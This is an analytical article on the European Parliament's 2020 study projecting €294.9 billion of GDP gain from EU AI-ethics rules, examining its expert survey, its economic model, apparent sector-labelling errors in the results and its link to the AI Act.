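# The European Parliament's 2020 projection of a €294.9 billion GDP gain from EU rules on AI ethics

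## What the study projected and how it fed into the AI Act

In September 2020 the European Parliamentary Research Service, the European Parliament's in-house research department, published an estimate of what the EU economy would gain from common rules on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). The study, *European framework on ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies*, was written by Tatjana Evas of the service's European Added Value Unit. It put the gain at up to €294.9 billion in additional GDP and 4.6 million additional jobs by 2030 (Evas, 2020). The consultancy Ecorys produced these figures by surveying a small group of experts and feeding their answers into a model of the EU economy. Olga Batura and four colleagues at Ecorys described that work in a research paper annexed to the study.

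The EU has since passed the AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, which sets binding requirements across the Union. A footnote in its preamble cites the Parliament resolution that the study accompanied. The figure is therefore part of the Act's history, but it is not a forecast of the Act's effects, because Evas and Ecorys estimated the value of a differently designed law that would have started in 2020.

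### Why the study exists

Most EU laws can begin only with a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets Parliament ask the Commission for a proposal. In 2020 Parliament's legal affairs committee was preparing such a request on AI ethics (procedure 2020/2012(INL)). The Spanish Socialist Ibán García del Blanco was the rapporteur, the member in charge of the text. Evas wrote the study to accompany the request.

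The study is a European added value assessment, which estimates the net benefit of acting at EU level instead of leaving a matter to the member states. Such an estimate also helps to make the legal case for EU action. In policy areas that the EU shares with its member states, the treaties allow it to act only where the member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves.

According to Evas's summary of a 2016 agreement on law-making, the Commission commits to answering each request from Parliament with a formal communication. If it declines to propose a law, it should give detailed reasons and respond to Parliament's added value analysis. The commitment to respond to the analysis applies to refusals, so once the Commission had decided to legislate, the clause did not require it to endorse or dispute a figure like €294.9 billion.

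Because of this purpose, the estimate covers only the effects of common EU action on quantities such as output and employment. Evas did not assess which ethical rules would be best, and neither she nor Ecorys tried to put a monetary value on ethics. The calculation assigns no separate value to avoiding a discriminatory decision, for example.

### The baseline and the two options

Ecorys compared two forms of EU action with a baseline, the projected EU economy without a new EU framework on AI ethics. The baseline still included the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, as well as consumer protection law, equality law and sector-specific rules. The experts were to assume that all relevant EU and national measures, in force or planned, would continue unchanged.

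That instruction leaves some doubt about what the baseline excludes. In 2019, before taking office as Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen had promised to propose legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first 100 days. The Commission followed with a white paper on AI in February 2020. An expert who took "in planning" literally could have included some form of EU legislation in the baseline and valued only what the options added to it.

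Both options use the same ethical framework, which Ecorys drew from the guidelines of the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. AI applications would have to respect human autonomy, prevent harm and be fair. Developers would have to give particular attention to vulnerable groups and to imbalances of power, such as those between employers and workers. Ecorys mentioned human oversight, audits and cybersecurity certification as possible ways to meet these requirements, but gave the experts no operational detail.

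Option 1, uniform rules, is an EU regulation, a single law that applies the same requirements across the EU. Evas calls this the "unified" approach; the term in the annex is "common approach". Option 2, coordinated rules, is a directive, a law that sets aims for each member state to write into its own legislation. Its ethical requirements are a minimum that member states may exceed. Member states also adapt their own supervisory bodies as they see fit, with no new governance structures at EU level.

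### The results

Both options raise output and employment above the baseline, and the directive does so by more.

| Difference from the baseline | Option 1 (uniform rules) | Option 2 (coordinated rules) |
|---|---|---|
| GDP in 2025 | €182 billion | €244.5 billion |
| GDP in 2030 | €221.8 billion (1.4%) | €294.9 billion (1.9%) |
| Jobs in 2025 | 3.2 million | 4.3 million |
| Jobs in 2030 | 3.3 million (1.6%) | 4.6 million (2.2%) |
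| Private consumption in 2030 | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Capital stock in 2030 | 0.7% | 0.9% |

The GDP figures are in constant 2019 prices, and each covers a single year. The €294.9 billion is how far GDP would be above its baseline level in 2030. The projected yearly gains for option 2 from 2020 to 2030 add up to roughly €2.2 trillion. By 2025, the yearly gain reaches about five-sixths of its 2030 level.

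The projected gains are spread across the whole economy, and the largest are outside the industries that build AI. Under option 2, trade, transport, accommodation and food services together gain €86 billion in value added and 1.68 million jobs by 2030. Information and communication, the sector that includes software, gains €9.9 billion, or 1.2% of its baseline value added. Ecorys mainly projected that ordinary businesses would use AI more widely and productively.

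The headline figure appears in several versions. In the executive summary, Evas writes "up to €294.9 billion", where "up to" marks the higher of the two options. The abstract on the European Parliament's *European framework on ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* web page omits "up to", which makes the top of the range look like the central estimate. The table in the annex gives €294,839 million, which rounds to €294.8 billion. The annex's abstract gives a range of "€221-299 billion", but the upper end does not match the table and looks like a mistake. These differences are small compared with the €73 billion gap between the two options.

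Evas describes the results as "initial, indicative" and in need of verification with further data. She explains that economists had no established method for this kind of estimate, nobody had agreed on a definition of AI or on the scope of EU action, and hardly any historical data existed on how quickly businesses adopt AI. According to a notice at the front, the opinions in the study do not represent an official position of Parliament.

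### Why common rules would raise GDP

A law that places duties on businesses would normally count as a cost in an economic model. For the rules to produce a net gain, their benefits must outweigh that cost, and Evas and Ecorys suggest several.

Ecorys's argument rests mainly on public acceptance. It starts from the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis proposed in 1989 to predict whether people will take up a new technology. Paul Pavlou later added trust and perceived risk to the model in research on online shopping. Ecorys reasons that people avoid AI products they distrust, which lowers demand, and that a scandal could provoke a backlash and harsher regulation. Common ethical rules would reassure the public, so more people would use AI and businesses would invest more in it. The surveyed experts who expected an economic benefit named social acceptance as its most important driver.

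Ecorys supports this with a warning from the physicist Jim Al-Khalili that AI could meet the kind of resistance that genetically modified crops met in Europe. It also cites experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues on "algorithm aversion", in which people who see an algorithm make a mistake lose confidence in it faster than they would in a human, even when the algorithm performs better overall. This is reasonable evidence that distrust slows adoption, but it doesn't show whether a law restores trust. Ecorys had to rely on the experts' judgement for the size of that effect.

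The next argument is that common rules would give companies legal certainty across the single market. By 2020 many member states had their own AI strategies, and some of these contained ethical principles. Denmark's listed six and provided for a national Data Ethics Council. If each country turned its principles into law, a company selling across the Union could face 27 sets of rules. Small firms that cannot afford legal advice might then leave the market or decide not to adopt new products. Common rules would avoid that and remove one obstacle to combining data from different countries. Ecorys expected little benefit from removing that obstacle, since technical and organisational barriers to sharing data would remain.

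Evas also expects an advantage from regulating first. With no comprehensive AI law anywhere else, the EU could set a standard that others would follow, as she believes it did with the GDPR. The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies that want access to the European market adopt EU rules and often apply them elsewhere too. Ecorys adds an example from the Canadian province of British Columbia, which had strict privacy rules for its public sector. Technology suppliers told schools there that compliance would cost too much for so small a market, but changed their products to meet similar standards after the GDPR took effect. The example illustrates the effect well, but it rests on one interview with a school district official. It also shows a benefit to a foreign jurisdiction rather than higher earnings for European firms.

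The annex also includes the opposing view. Daniel Castro and colleagues at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in 2019 that the GDPR burdens European AI developers with compliance costs and consent requirements that their American and Chinese competitors do not face. Ecorys answered that few studies show a significant loss to the European economy, and presented its own projection as evidence that the fear is unfounded. This answer is partly circular, because the projection starts from the experts' expectation of a benefit.

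Most of the published reasons for EU action favour the option with the smaller projected gain. Evas scored both options on five kinds of benefit that the model could not express in money. Uniform rules scored higher on legal certainty, competitive position, access to data and the spread of European values. Coordinated rules scored higher only on social acceptance, perhaps because national governments can adapt them to local sensitivities. Ecorys also writes that the benefits "can only be achieved when Europe projects a single standard". Yet the €294.9 billion projection is for coordinated rules, which permit different national standards.

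Evas acknowledges that the preference for option 2 comes largely from the experts' answers, and she asks for more research before anyone chooses between the two. She concludes more firmly that either form of EU action would be better than none.

### From the study to Parliament's request

Parliament was already working on the request months before the study appeared. Parltrack, a website that collects the Parliament's procedural records, shows that members of the culture committee were amending a draft opinion in April 2020, five months before Evas finished the study. Members proposed 1,489 amendments across all committees.

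The legal affairs committee's text, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), is dated 8 October. Its opening list of documents that Parliament has taken into account does not include the study. The resolution that the full Parliament adopted on 20 October, whose Romanian version is the European Parliament's *Cadrul de aspecte etice asociate cu inteligența artificială, robotica și tehnologiile conexe* (2020), lists the study by title, with a footnote linking to it.

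That listing is the clearest documented use of the study. The recitals, which give Parliament's reasons for acting, mention neither the €294.9 billion nor the 4.6 million jobs. Parliament's economic reasoning is similar to Evas's, though. Members wrote that a framework based on European values would "represent added value" by giving the Union a unique competitive advantage and boosting the internal market. But the same passage was already in the committee's report, which did not list the study, so it doesn't prove that the study persuaded anyone.

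In both texts, members also said that an impact assessment must carefully examine the consequences before the EU took further legislative steps, so they did not regard the added value assessment as settling the costs and benefits. They asked for a proportionate approach to small businesses and start-ups and warned against unnecessary burdens.

The European Parliament passed the resolution by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020). Parliament asked the Commission for a regulation on ethical principles for developing, deploying and using AI and robotics. Each member state would appoint an independent public body to supervise compliance, and the Commission or another EU body would coordinate the work. People would have a right to redress, and the law would limit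 biometric recognition, such as identifying people by their faces.

The heaviest duties would apply only to high-risk technologies, which the committee's report defines as those carrying a significant risk of injury or harm in breach of fundamental rights or safety rules. It proposes an exhaustive list of high-risk sectors and uses. A technology would have to match both a listed sector and a listed use, so a risky use in an unlisted sector would not qualify. An external assessment would decide this in advance. Products that passed could receive a European certificate of ethical compliance, which public authorities might require when buying high-risk systems.

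Parliament therefore cited the study but asked for something other than the option projected to add €294.9 billion. It wanted a regulation, as in option 1, for which Ecorys had projected a gain of €221.8 billion. It also wanted to concentrate the binding duties on high-risk AI, whereas the experts had considered principles for AI applications in general. Ecorys did not estimate the effect of combining a regulation with this focus on high-risk AI.

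### From the request to the Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The final law's preamble refers to the protection of ethical principles as specifically requested by Parliament. The accompanying footnote, as reproduced in an unofficial online copy titled *Recital (5)*, cites the resolution of 20 October 2020. Citations therefore connect the study to the resolution and the resolution to the Act, through the request for legislation. They do not show that the €294.9 billion projection influenced the Commission, which had promised a law before Evas or Ecorys produced any number.

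The Act is a regulation, so it resembles option 1 in legal form. It also creates a European AI Board and gives the Commission supervisory powers over general-purpose models, the large systems that can perform many different tasks. Option 2 ruled out new EU-level structures of this kind. The study's figure for option 1, €221.8 billion, is therefore a better starting point for estimating the Act's effect than the headline figure, which is a third higher.

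Even that figure fits the Act poorly, because the Act grades its duties by risk. It prohibits a few practices and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Some other systems, including chatbots, face mainly transparency duties, and most remaining uses of AI face few or none. These narrower duties should cost businesses less than a law covering every application, but they might also do less for public trust, which was supposed to produce most of the projected gain. The study gives no basis for judging which effect would be larger.

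Ecorys also assumed that the EU would act in 2020 and that the direct effects would build up in equal steps until 2025, but the Act did not enter into force until 1 August 2024. Its prohibitions took effect in February 2025, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. As passed, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most other provisions, with an extra year for AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, the part of the Act closest to what Parliament had asked for.

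None of those high-risk requirements applied in 2025, yet the projection includes €182 billion to €244.5 billion of additional GDP for that year. If the same build-up began in 2026, it would be complete in 2031, a year after the projection ends.

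## The expert survey that supplied the numbers

Ecorys found no published estimates of how ethical rules for AI affect an economy, and it distrusted older data. In the annex to Evas's study, it argued that the digital economy changes too fast for past assumptions about the effects of policy to hold. It gave the example of competition law, which had long judged companies by their short-term effect on prices, a measure by which Google and Facebook looked entirely beneficial.

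Ecorys asked experts for their estimates using the Delphi method, a survey in rounds in which anonymous experts see the group's answers and may revise their own. The method originated at RAND, an American research organisation, in the late 1940s. Ecorys preferred it to a workshop because anonymity stops a forceful or senior participant from swaying the others.

The Delphi method has a fairly good record. In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, Rowe and Wright reviewed studies that compared it with other ways of pooling opinion. Delphi groups beat simple averages of separate answers in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. But Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured methods, and they cautioned that laboratory versions differ from the original design. McKiernan (2007) recommends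 the method for technological upheavals, which change the thing under study so much that statistical models fail. AI in 2020 fits that description, so the choice of method is easy to defend, but there are problems with who answered and how Ecorys framed the questions.

### The panel

Ecorys wanted at least five experts in each of eight sectors. In May and June 2020 it approached 245 people from business associations, public institutions, universities and Commission expert groups, among others. Of these, 43 agreed to take part, 42 started the first round and 38 completed it.

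| Sector | First round (started) | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Automotive | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Construction | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Energy | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Finance | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Health care | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Telecommunications | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Transport | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 42 | 25 | 28 |

The total number of experts is normal for a Delphi survey. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*, a review of the method, suggests 8 to 23 participants. But Ecorys calculated its results sector by sector, so in practice it ran eight panels of one to seven people. The same review says that a panel of ten can be highly unstable, because each member supplies a tenth of the answers. In the third round, the two energy experts each supplied half of the answers for their sector, and the only finance expert supplied all of the answers for finance.

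Manyara, Purvis and colleagues (2024), in *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys*, drew random subsamples from three large Delphi surveys in health research and checked how often each reproduced the full group's median rating. Subsamples of 20 people matched it on 68% of items on average, and reaching 80% took 60 to 80 people. The researchers suggest 20 to 30 participants for each stakeholder group. The participants were rating the importance of items, so the percentages do not apply directly to forecasts, and a panel that gives stable answers can still be wrong. But the smallest subsample tested was almost three times the size of Ecorys's largest sector panel.

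Self-selection may also have biased the results, because only 17% of the people Ecorys approached started the survey. Manyara and colleagues cite response rates of 61% to 93% for recent Delphi surveys on research guidelines, although in one of their own three datasets only 384 of about 1,500 invited people completed the first round. People who chose to take part may view EU rules on AI more or less favourably than those who ignored the invitation. Ecorys does not compare the two groups, so the direction of any bias is unknown.

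Ecorys completed its three Delphi rounds in seven weeks and left the second open for six days, which can't have helped. Thirteen of the 38 experts it contacted for the second round did not reply. By comparison, the SHERPA project's three-round Delphi study on the ethics of AI and big data ran from July 2019 to October 2020.

Ecorys chose people for their proven knowledge of AI in their own sector and did not require them to know about AI ethics or policy. They were well placed to judge how quickly farms or banks would adopt new tools. But the survey also asked them how an EU regulation would change demand for their sector's products, and how a directive would compare. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends choosing experts with substantive knowledge of the quantities in question and asking them about things they could observe directly. No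 expert had observed the effect of either law. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) distinguishes topics on which experts have a basis for prediction from topics on which they do not, and the difference between two hypothetical laws may well be a topic of the second kind.

### From words to percentages

The first round had ten questions for each of three situations: the baseline, option 1 and option 2. Seven of the ten supplied material for the model. They concerned the outlook five years ahead for job openings, the number of people qualified and willing to work, demand for products, productivity, innovation, investment and transparency. The model could not use the other three, which concerned environmental damage, integration between sectors and the emergence of new sub-sectors.

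For each question, experts could answer that the quantity would stay roughly unchanged, or that it would rise or fall "moderately" (1% to 5%) or "substantially" (5% to 10%). Ecorys replaced each answer with the middle of its range, 3% or 7.5%, and weighted it by the share of respondents who chose it:

Input = 7.5% × (share expecting a substantial rise − share expecting a substantial fall) + 3% × (share expecting a moderate rise − share expecting a moderate fall)

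If one of five experts expects a moderate rise and four expect no change, the input is one-fifth of 3%, or 0.6%. Ecorys recorded that value for construction demand under option 1, and construction had five respondents in the first round. Other combinations of answers could produce the same number, but the example shows that the input can be positive even when most of a panel expects no effect. One more expert answering "moderately" instead of "unchanged" would double the input.

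Ecorys counted a sector as having reached consensus when at least 65% of its experts agreed on the direction of a change. Two people are enough in a panel of three. Where a sector fell short, Ecorys showed its experts how the group had answered, asked them to reconsider and invited them to give reasons. The telecommunications experts agreed on everything in the first round, so Ecorys asked them only for reasons. Ecorys kept the original answers of experts who dropped out after the first round.

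Averaging the experts' answers hides disagreement. An input of 1% could mean that two of six experts expect a moderate rise and four expect no change, or that four expect a moderate rise and two expect a moderate fall. Both panels meet the 65% consensus threshold, but the experts in the second disagree about whether the law helps or harms their sector.

Specialists in expert elicitation, the formal collection of expert judgements, often ask for a range of possible values and the probability of each. *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments* notes a growing need for such answers, although most of the literature covers methods that yield single values. Ecorys's questions produced single values, with no measure of how sure each expert was. The scale also lacked a "don't know" answer. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human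 Health Risks* reports that participants in an elicitation about two chemicals missed having that option and considered it very important. Ecorys allowed "other, please specify" but moved those replies into the standard categories.

### The repeated productivity questions

When Ecorys ran the model with the answers from the first two rounds, it got what it called "unrealistic results". It traced the problem to productivity and innovation and put those questions to the experts again in July, on a much narrower scale. The new choices were "roughly unchanged" and a minimal (0.1% to 0.3%), moderate (0.3% to 0.5%) or substantial (0.5% to 1%) increase. A "moderate" increase, which had counted as 3% in June, now counted as 0.4%. The midpoint of the highest new range, 0.75%, was a quarter of the June value for a "moderate" increase.

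Ecorys wanted respondents to compare two versions of the economy five years ahead, one with the law and one without. It suspected that some had instead compared the future with the present, and so counted growth that would have happened anyway as an effect of the law. Ecorys added that productivity and innovation are harder to picture than jobs or demand.

This explanation is plausible, but the same misreading could have affected the other answers, since a respondent with a clear idea of product demand could still compare the wrong years. The questions on job openings, labour supply, demand and investment still kept the wider scale, as did the question on transparency, which Ecorys had listed among the less tangible topics.

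The new scale also had no option for reporting a decline. Ecorys says it based the choices on the consensus among experts, so it may have considered the direction of the effect settled. But in the finance chapter of its literature review, Ecorys warns that an ethical framework is likely to hamper AI development in banking and insurance and leave European companies behind their overseas competitors. The only finance respondent in July had no way to report such a loss in productivity or innovation.

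Modellers often revisit inputs that give implausible output, and here the revision probably made the projection smaller, but Ecorys set narrow limits on the productivity effect after seeing the model's results from the first answers. Readers also can't fully retrace the calculation. If midpoints are used, a single respondent's answer can produce an input of 0%, 0.2%, 0.4% or 0.75%, but the table shows 0.25% for innovation in finance under option 2.

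### Why option 2 scores higher

The experts judged option 1 against the baseline and option 2 against option 1. Ecorys then combined the two answers to express option 2 relative to the baseline. In agriculture, for example, the experts' answers put demand 4% above the baseline under option 1 and a further 3.25% higher under option 2, which compounds to a rise of about 7.4%. Because option 2's total included the effect attributed to option 1, any positive answer about option 2 put it ahead.

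The experts sometimes gave option 2 lower figures than option 1. They put health care investment 1.88% lower and labour supply in finance 2.63% lower. But 43 of the 56 inputs for option 2 are positive, which explains why the directive leads in the final results.

That lead depends on the experts having understood the comparison. In all eight sectors, the further rise in demand under option 2 is no larger than the initial rise under option 1. If the experts mistakenly compared option 2 with the baseline instead of with option 1, their answers would put it behind option 1 on demand in seven sectors and level with it in construction. Combining the answers would then count much of the same benefit twice. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but Ecorys suspected a similar error in the productivity questions.

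Even if the preference is genuine, its meaning is unclear. Ecorys mostly attributes it to the link between local flexibility and public acceptance, and cites a 2019 Eurobarometer poll in which 57% of Dutch respondents, but only 17% of Estonians, were concerned that AI could lead to discrimination. Evas similarly concludes that the experts preferred coordination to "more intrusive" harmonisation. Yet Ecorys writes in its closing remarks that "the stronger that regulatory framework, the clearer the benefits", and gives option 2 as proof, though elsewhere it calls the same option the "least interventionist".

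The two readings are partly compatible, since some member states would probably go beyond the directive's minimum. But one suggests that the EU should leave more to national governments, and the other that it should regulate more firmly. Option 2 combined national discretion with the possibility of stricter rules, so the scores cannot show which feature the experts valued.

### The study's own caveats

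Evas concedes much of this. She describes the survey as small and not strictly representative in the way a Eurobarometer poll is. She thinks the limitations "undoubtedly affected the sensitivity of the final results", but defends the survey as a complement to the little data available.

Other work on elicitation supports that defence up to a point. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* describes formal elicitation as one of the few options when policy cannot wait for conclusive evidence. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* agrees that it can be valuable then, but warns against using it as a cheap alternative to research. By that standard, the Ecorys survey is useful as an initial indication that a few dozen people who knew AI in their own industries mostly expected common rules to help. It is much weaker evidence of how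 large the benefit would be, because the size of each input depended heavily on the percentages that Ecorys attached to the answers.

Ecorys was more confident than Evas. It called its choice of experts representative within each sector, a strong claim for panels this small. *Framework on ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (Pankowska, 2020), the catalogue entry for the annex she co-wrote, goes further. Its abstract does not mention the survey and states that the study "demonstrates" net economic benefits.

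## The economic model that turned survey answers into GDP and jobs

The survey gave Ecorys 56 percentages for each option. To turn these into a figure for the whole economy, Ecorys used a computable general equilibrium (CGE) model. This is a set of equations for households, firms, government and trade that is solved to show how a change in one part of the economy affects the rest. Ecorys published the equations and survey inputs in the annex to Evas's study, so readers can check some of the results. The headline total probably passes that check, but most of the figures for individual sectors do not.

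### How the model works

A CGE model contains a price for every product and every kind of labour. A computer searches for the prices at which supply equals demand in all markets at once. If consumers want more food, for example, farms hire more workers and bid up wages. Builders then face higher labour costs, while farm workers have more to spend on housing. UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, notes that this kind of analysis can account for all the links between sectors, which a survey of separate industries cannot do.

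Ecorys's distrust of older data also led it to prefer a CGE model to purely statistical methods, which extrapolate from past patterns. *The Influence of Computable General Equilibrium Models on Policy* (Devarajan and Robinson, 2002) describes a good precedent for this choice. During the oil crises of the 1970s, economists had statistical models estimated from years of fairly stable oil prices. Those models missed important effects of a large price rise, so economists built CGE models to capture them.

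Ecorys divided the economy into 11 sectors. In each, a representative firm combines skilled and unskilled labour with public and private capital. Its output depends on the amounts it uses and on total factor productivity (TFP), which is how much it can produce from given amounts of labour and capital. A single household decides how much to work, spend and save. The household and firms decide each year without planning ahead, and each year's investment adds to the next year's capital.

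The numbers in the equations come mainly from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Ecorys used 2016 data from 24 member states, leaving out Croatia, Estonia and Sweden because their data had gaps. It arranged the data in a table of payments between the parts of the economy and adjusted the entries until each part's income matched its outgoings. The model assumes that all markets were in balance in 2016.

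### What Ecorys fed into it

The survey answers entered the model as five kinds of shocks, or changes imposed from outside: labour demand, labour supply, product demand, investment and total factor productivity (TFP). The first four came directly from the matching survey questions. For each, Ecorys worked out how far it had to move a coefficient to produce the experts' percentage with the rest of the economy held constant. It then let the rest of the economy adjust.

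This procedure can enlarge the experts' estimates. Under option 1, the agriculture panel's answers amounted to 1% more job openings in five years and 2% more people qualified and willing to work. The model turned these and the other shocks into a 3.5% rise in farm employment by 2025. Ecorys explains that labour supply and demand rise together and so amplify each other. But it asked the experts for the outlook in five years and did not tell them to ignore such feedback. If any expert had already allowed for it, the model would have counted part of the effect twice.

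TFP needed a formula because the survey had no single question about it. Ecorys combined three answers:

TFP gain = (0.85 × productivity + 0.15 × innovation) × (1 + transparency)

For construction under option 1, productivity and innovation both rise by 0.56% and transparency by 3%, so the gain is 0.56% × 1.03, or about 0.58%. Ecorys took the weight of 0.15 from research on how innovations spread, which puts innovators and early adopters at 10% to 15% of the population. It is not obvious why the share of early adopters should determine how much innovation adds to productivity, but the choice has little effect because most panels gave similar answers to the productivity and innovation questions. Transparency has even less effect, adding at most 0.024 percentage points to any surveyed sector's TFP under option 1, although it is one of the things that ethical rules would change most directly.

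The shocks grow in equal yearly steps from 2020 until they reach full size in 2025. They then stay constant, though GDP continues to rise slowly as capital accumulates. The results for option 2 therefore include €32.6 billion of extra GDP and 646,000 extra jobs in 2020, even though Parliament did not adopt its request for a law until October of that year.

None of the five shocks represents compliance costs, meaning what firms and authorities spend to meet legal requirements. In the model, a firm's profit is its value added minus wages and payments for capital, with no term for audits, documentation or legal advice. Experts could have allowed for such costs in their answers, for example by giving a lower figure for investment, but Ecorys did not ask about them separately.

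The model had a precedent for including costs, because it follows the structure of one that Ecorys and two other consultancies built for a review of EU telecoms rules. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2016) quotes an appraisal of the telecoms model by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's own research service. The appraisal noted that immediate costs entered the calculation as investment and public spending, and it approved of the approach. The telecoms study (Godlovitch, van Gorp and colleagues, 2016) projected 1.3 million jobs by 2025. The ethical framework, whose costs had no separate input in the model, was projected to create 4.3 million by the same year under option 2.

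### Car makers stand in for all manufacturing

The survey covered eight industries, but the model needed inputs for 11 sectors that together make up the whole economy, so Ecorys used answers about some industries to represent others. Answers about the car industry represented all manufacturing, including food, chemicals and clothing. Answers about transport also represented shops, hotels and restaurants, and those about health care also represented public administration, defence and education. Real estate had no panel of its own, so Ecorys averaged the answers for construction and finance.

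These substitutions affect a large part of the result. Manufacturing, the trade and transport group and the public services group produce more than half of the EU's output. The trade and transport group supplies about a third of the projected gain in value added under option 2. That estimate is based on answers from the small transport panel, whose members Ecorys had not chosen for their knowledge of retail or hotels.

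Ecorys calls the eight surveyed industries a representative subset of the economy, but their answers give reason to doubt that ethical rules would affect neighbouring industries in similar ways. For job openings under option 1, the answers range from a fall of 1.2% in construction to a rise of 4.5% in telecommunications. With differences that large, there is little basis for assuming that a clothing factory would respond like a car maker.

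### From percentages to euros

The model's main results are percentage differences from the baseline. Ecorys could not use the model's own baseline to convert them into euros, because it covered only 24 countries and did not account for the COVID-19 recession. Ecorys therefore built a separate baseline from EU GDP and employment in 2019. For 2020 and 2021 it applied the growth rates in the Commission's Spring 2020 forecast, and from 2022 it assumed that GDP and employment would grow at their average rates for 2000 to 2019. It also kept each sector's share of the economy fixed at its 2019 level.

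The published figures imply a baseline GDP of roughly €15.6 trillion in 2030, at 2019 prices. The €294.9 billion gain is 1.9% of that baseline, and each tenth of a percentage point is worth about €16 billion. Ecorys also calculated the gain at 2030 prices, as €350.5 billion. The baseline matters much less than the percentage. A baseline that was 5% too high would overstate the gain by about €15 billion.

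### Where the 1.9% comes from

Ecorys did not publish the contribution of each shock, but a standard approximation gives a rough idea:

GDP growth ≈ labour's share of income × employment growth + capital's share × capital growth + TFP growth

If labour earns 60% of national income and capital 40%, the 2.2% rise in employment under option 2 contributes about 1.3 percentage points to GDP growth, the 0.9% increase in capital about 0.4 points, and total factor productivity about 0.5. These add up to 2.2 points rather than the projected 1.9, so the method is only a guide to the proportions. Even so, more than half of the gain comes from more people working, and only about a quarter from higher productivity.

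This doesn't fit easily with the argument that the rules would work mainly by raising public trust in AI, and therefore demand for it. In the model, output can rise only with more labour, more capital or higher TFP, so stronger demand raises GDP mainly by drawing more people into work and encouraging investment. Most of the €294.9 billion therefore depends on employment, and so largely on the experts' answers about job openings and willingness to work, for which Ecorys never narrowed the scale.

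In the published equations, the household decides separately how much labour to supply to each sector, with no limit on the total. If energy experts expect more people to want to work in energy, the model adds those people to the workforce without directly subtracting them from other sectors. Higher income makes the household somewhat less willing to work, which only indirectly limits the total. But the experts may have expected these workers to leave other industries, in which case the gain for the whole economy would be much smaller.

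### The sector results appear under the wrong names

The TFP formula and the survey inputs are public, so anyone can recalculate the TFP gains. For option 1, only the recalculated figure for agriculture matches the one Ecorys published. Ecorys's table lists the 0.58% calculated above for construction under "industry", which here means mainly energy, mining and water supply. It lists 0.36%, the correct result for energy, under construction.

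The published values match the recalculated ones in all 11 rows if the sectors are sorted alphabetically by short name (agriculture, construction, finance, industry, information and so on). It looks as if the values were in this order and someone labelled them with a list of names in a different order. Agriculture comes first in both lists, which explains why its figure is right. The same reordering works for option 2, with one value off by 0.01.

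The published instructions for combining survey answers contain mistakes in two rows, so the method for those rows has to be guessed. The instruction for professional services refers to itself, and the one for other services counts finance twice. Averaging finance and health care reproduces the published values for professional services under both options. Averaging transport, telecommunications, finance and health care does the same for other services.

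The employment results fit the same pattern:

| Sector | TFP gain, option 1: published | TFP gain, option 1: recalculated | Job gain, option 2: published | Job gain, option 2: reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 0.32% | 0.32% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Industry (mainly energy, mining, water) | 0.58% | 0.36% | 3.4% | 9.3% |
| Manufacturing | 0.21% | 0.29% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Construction | 0.36% | 0.58% | 9.3% | 3.4% |
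| Trade, transport, hotels, restaurants | 0.42% | 0.32% | 5.6% | 2.1% |
| Information and communication | 0.29% | 0.42% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Finance | 0.35% | 0.21% | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| Real estate | 0.32% | 0.39% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Professional and support services | 0.44% | 0.32% | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| Public services | 0.39% | 0.44% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Other services | 0.32% | 0.35% | 2.1% | 3.4% |

As published, the job gains are hard to reconcile with the survey. The construction experts expected fewer job openings under both options, yet construction has the largest gain, 9.3%. The telecommunications experts expected the greatest rise in openings, yet information and communication has the smallest gain, 0.7%. After reordering, the 9.3% belongs to the energy group, whose experts gave high figures for both openings and willing workers. Information and communication then gains 5.6%. Ecorys seems to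 have noticed the odd construction figure, because it advised readers to treat it as an upper bound.

The mix-up in the names probably happened when Ecorys labelled the results, so the €294.9 billion is probably unaffected. If the names had already been wrong when Ecorys ran the model, the error would also have distorted the total. Dividing each sector's extra jobs by its percentage gain gives the sector's relative size, which can be used to calculate a weighted average of the gains. As published, the sector gains average 2.4% for option 1 and 3.2% for option 2, well above the published totals of 1.6% and 2.2%. After reordering, they average 1.7% and 2.3%, which is close to the totals given the rounding. The same test on value added gives 1.4% and 1.9%, equal to the published GDP gains.

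The job figures by sector contain another error. Every sector's figure for option 2 is about 1.38 times its figure for option 1, which is also the ratio between the two totals. Ecorys apparently scaled up the distribution of jobs from option 1. As a result, manufacturing gains 334,000 jobs under option 1 and 460,000 under option 2, although its published percentage gain falls from 1.7% to 0.8%.

With both errors corrected, the trade and transport group would gain about 1 million jobs under option 2 instead of 1.68 million. Information and communication would gain about 300,000 instead of 49,000. These figures are approximate because they rely on rounded percentages.

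The errors carried over into the study's executive summary, where Evas names arts and entertainment as the sector with the largest percentage gain in value added, industry in TFP and construction in employment. After reordering, the leading sectors are trade and transport, construction, and industry, respectively. Neither Parliament nor Ecorys appears to have published a correction or a reply on these points.

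### Testing a CGE result

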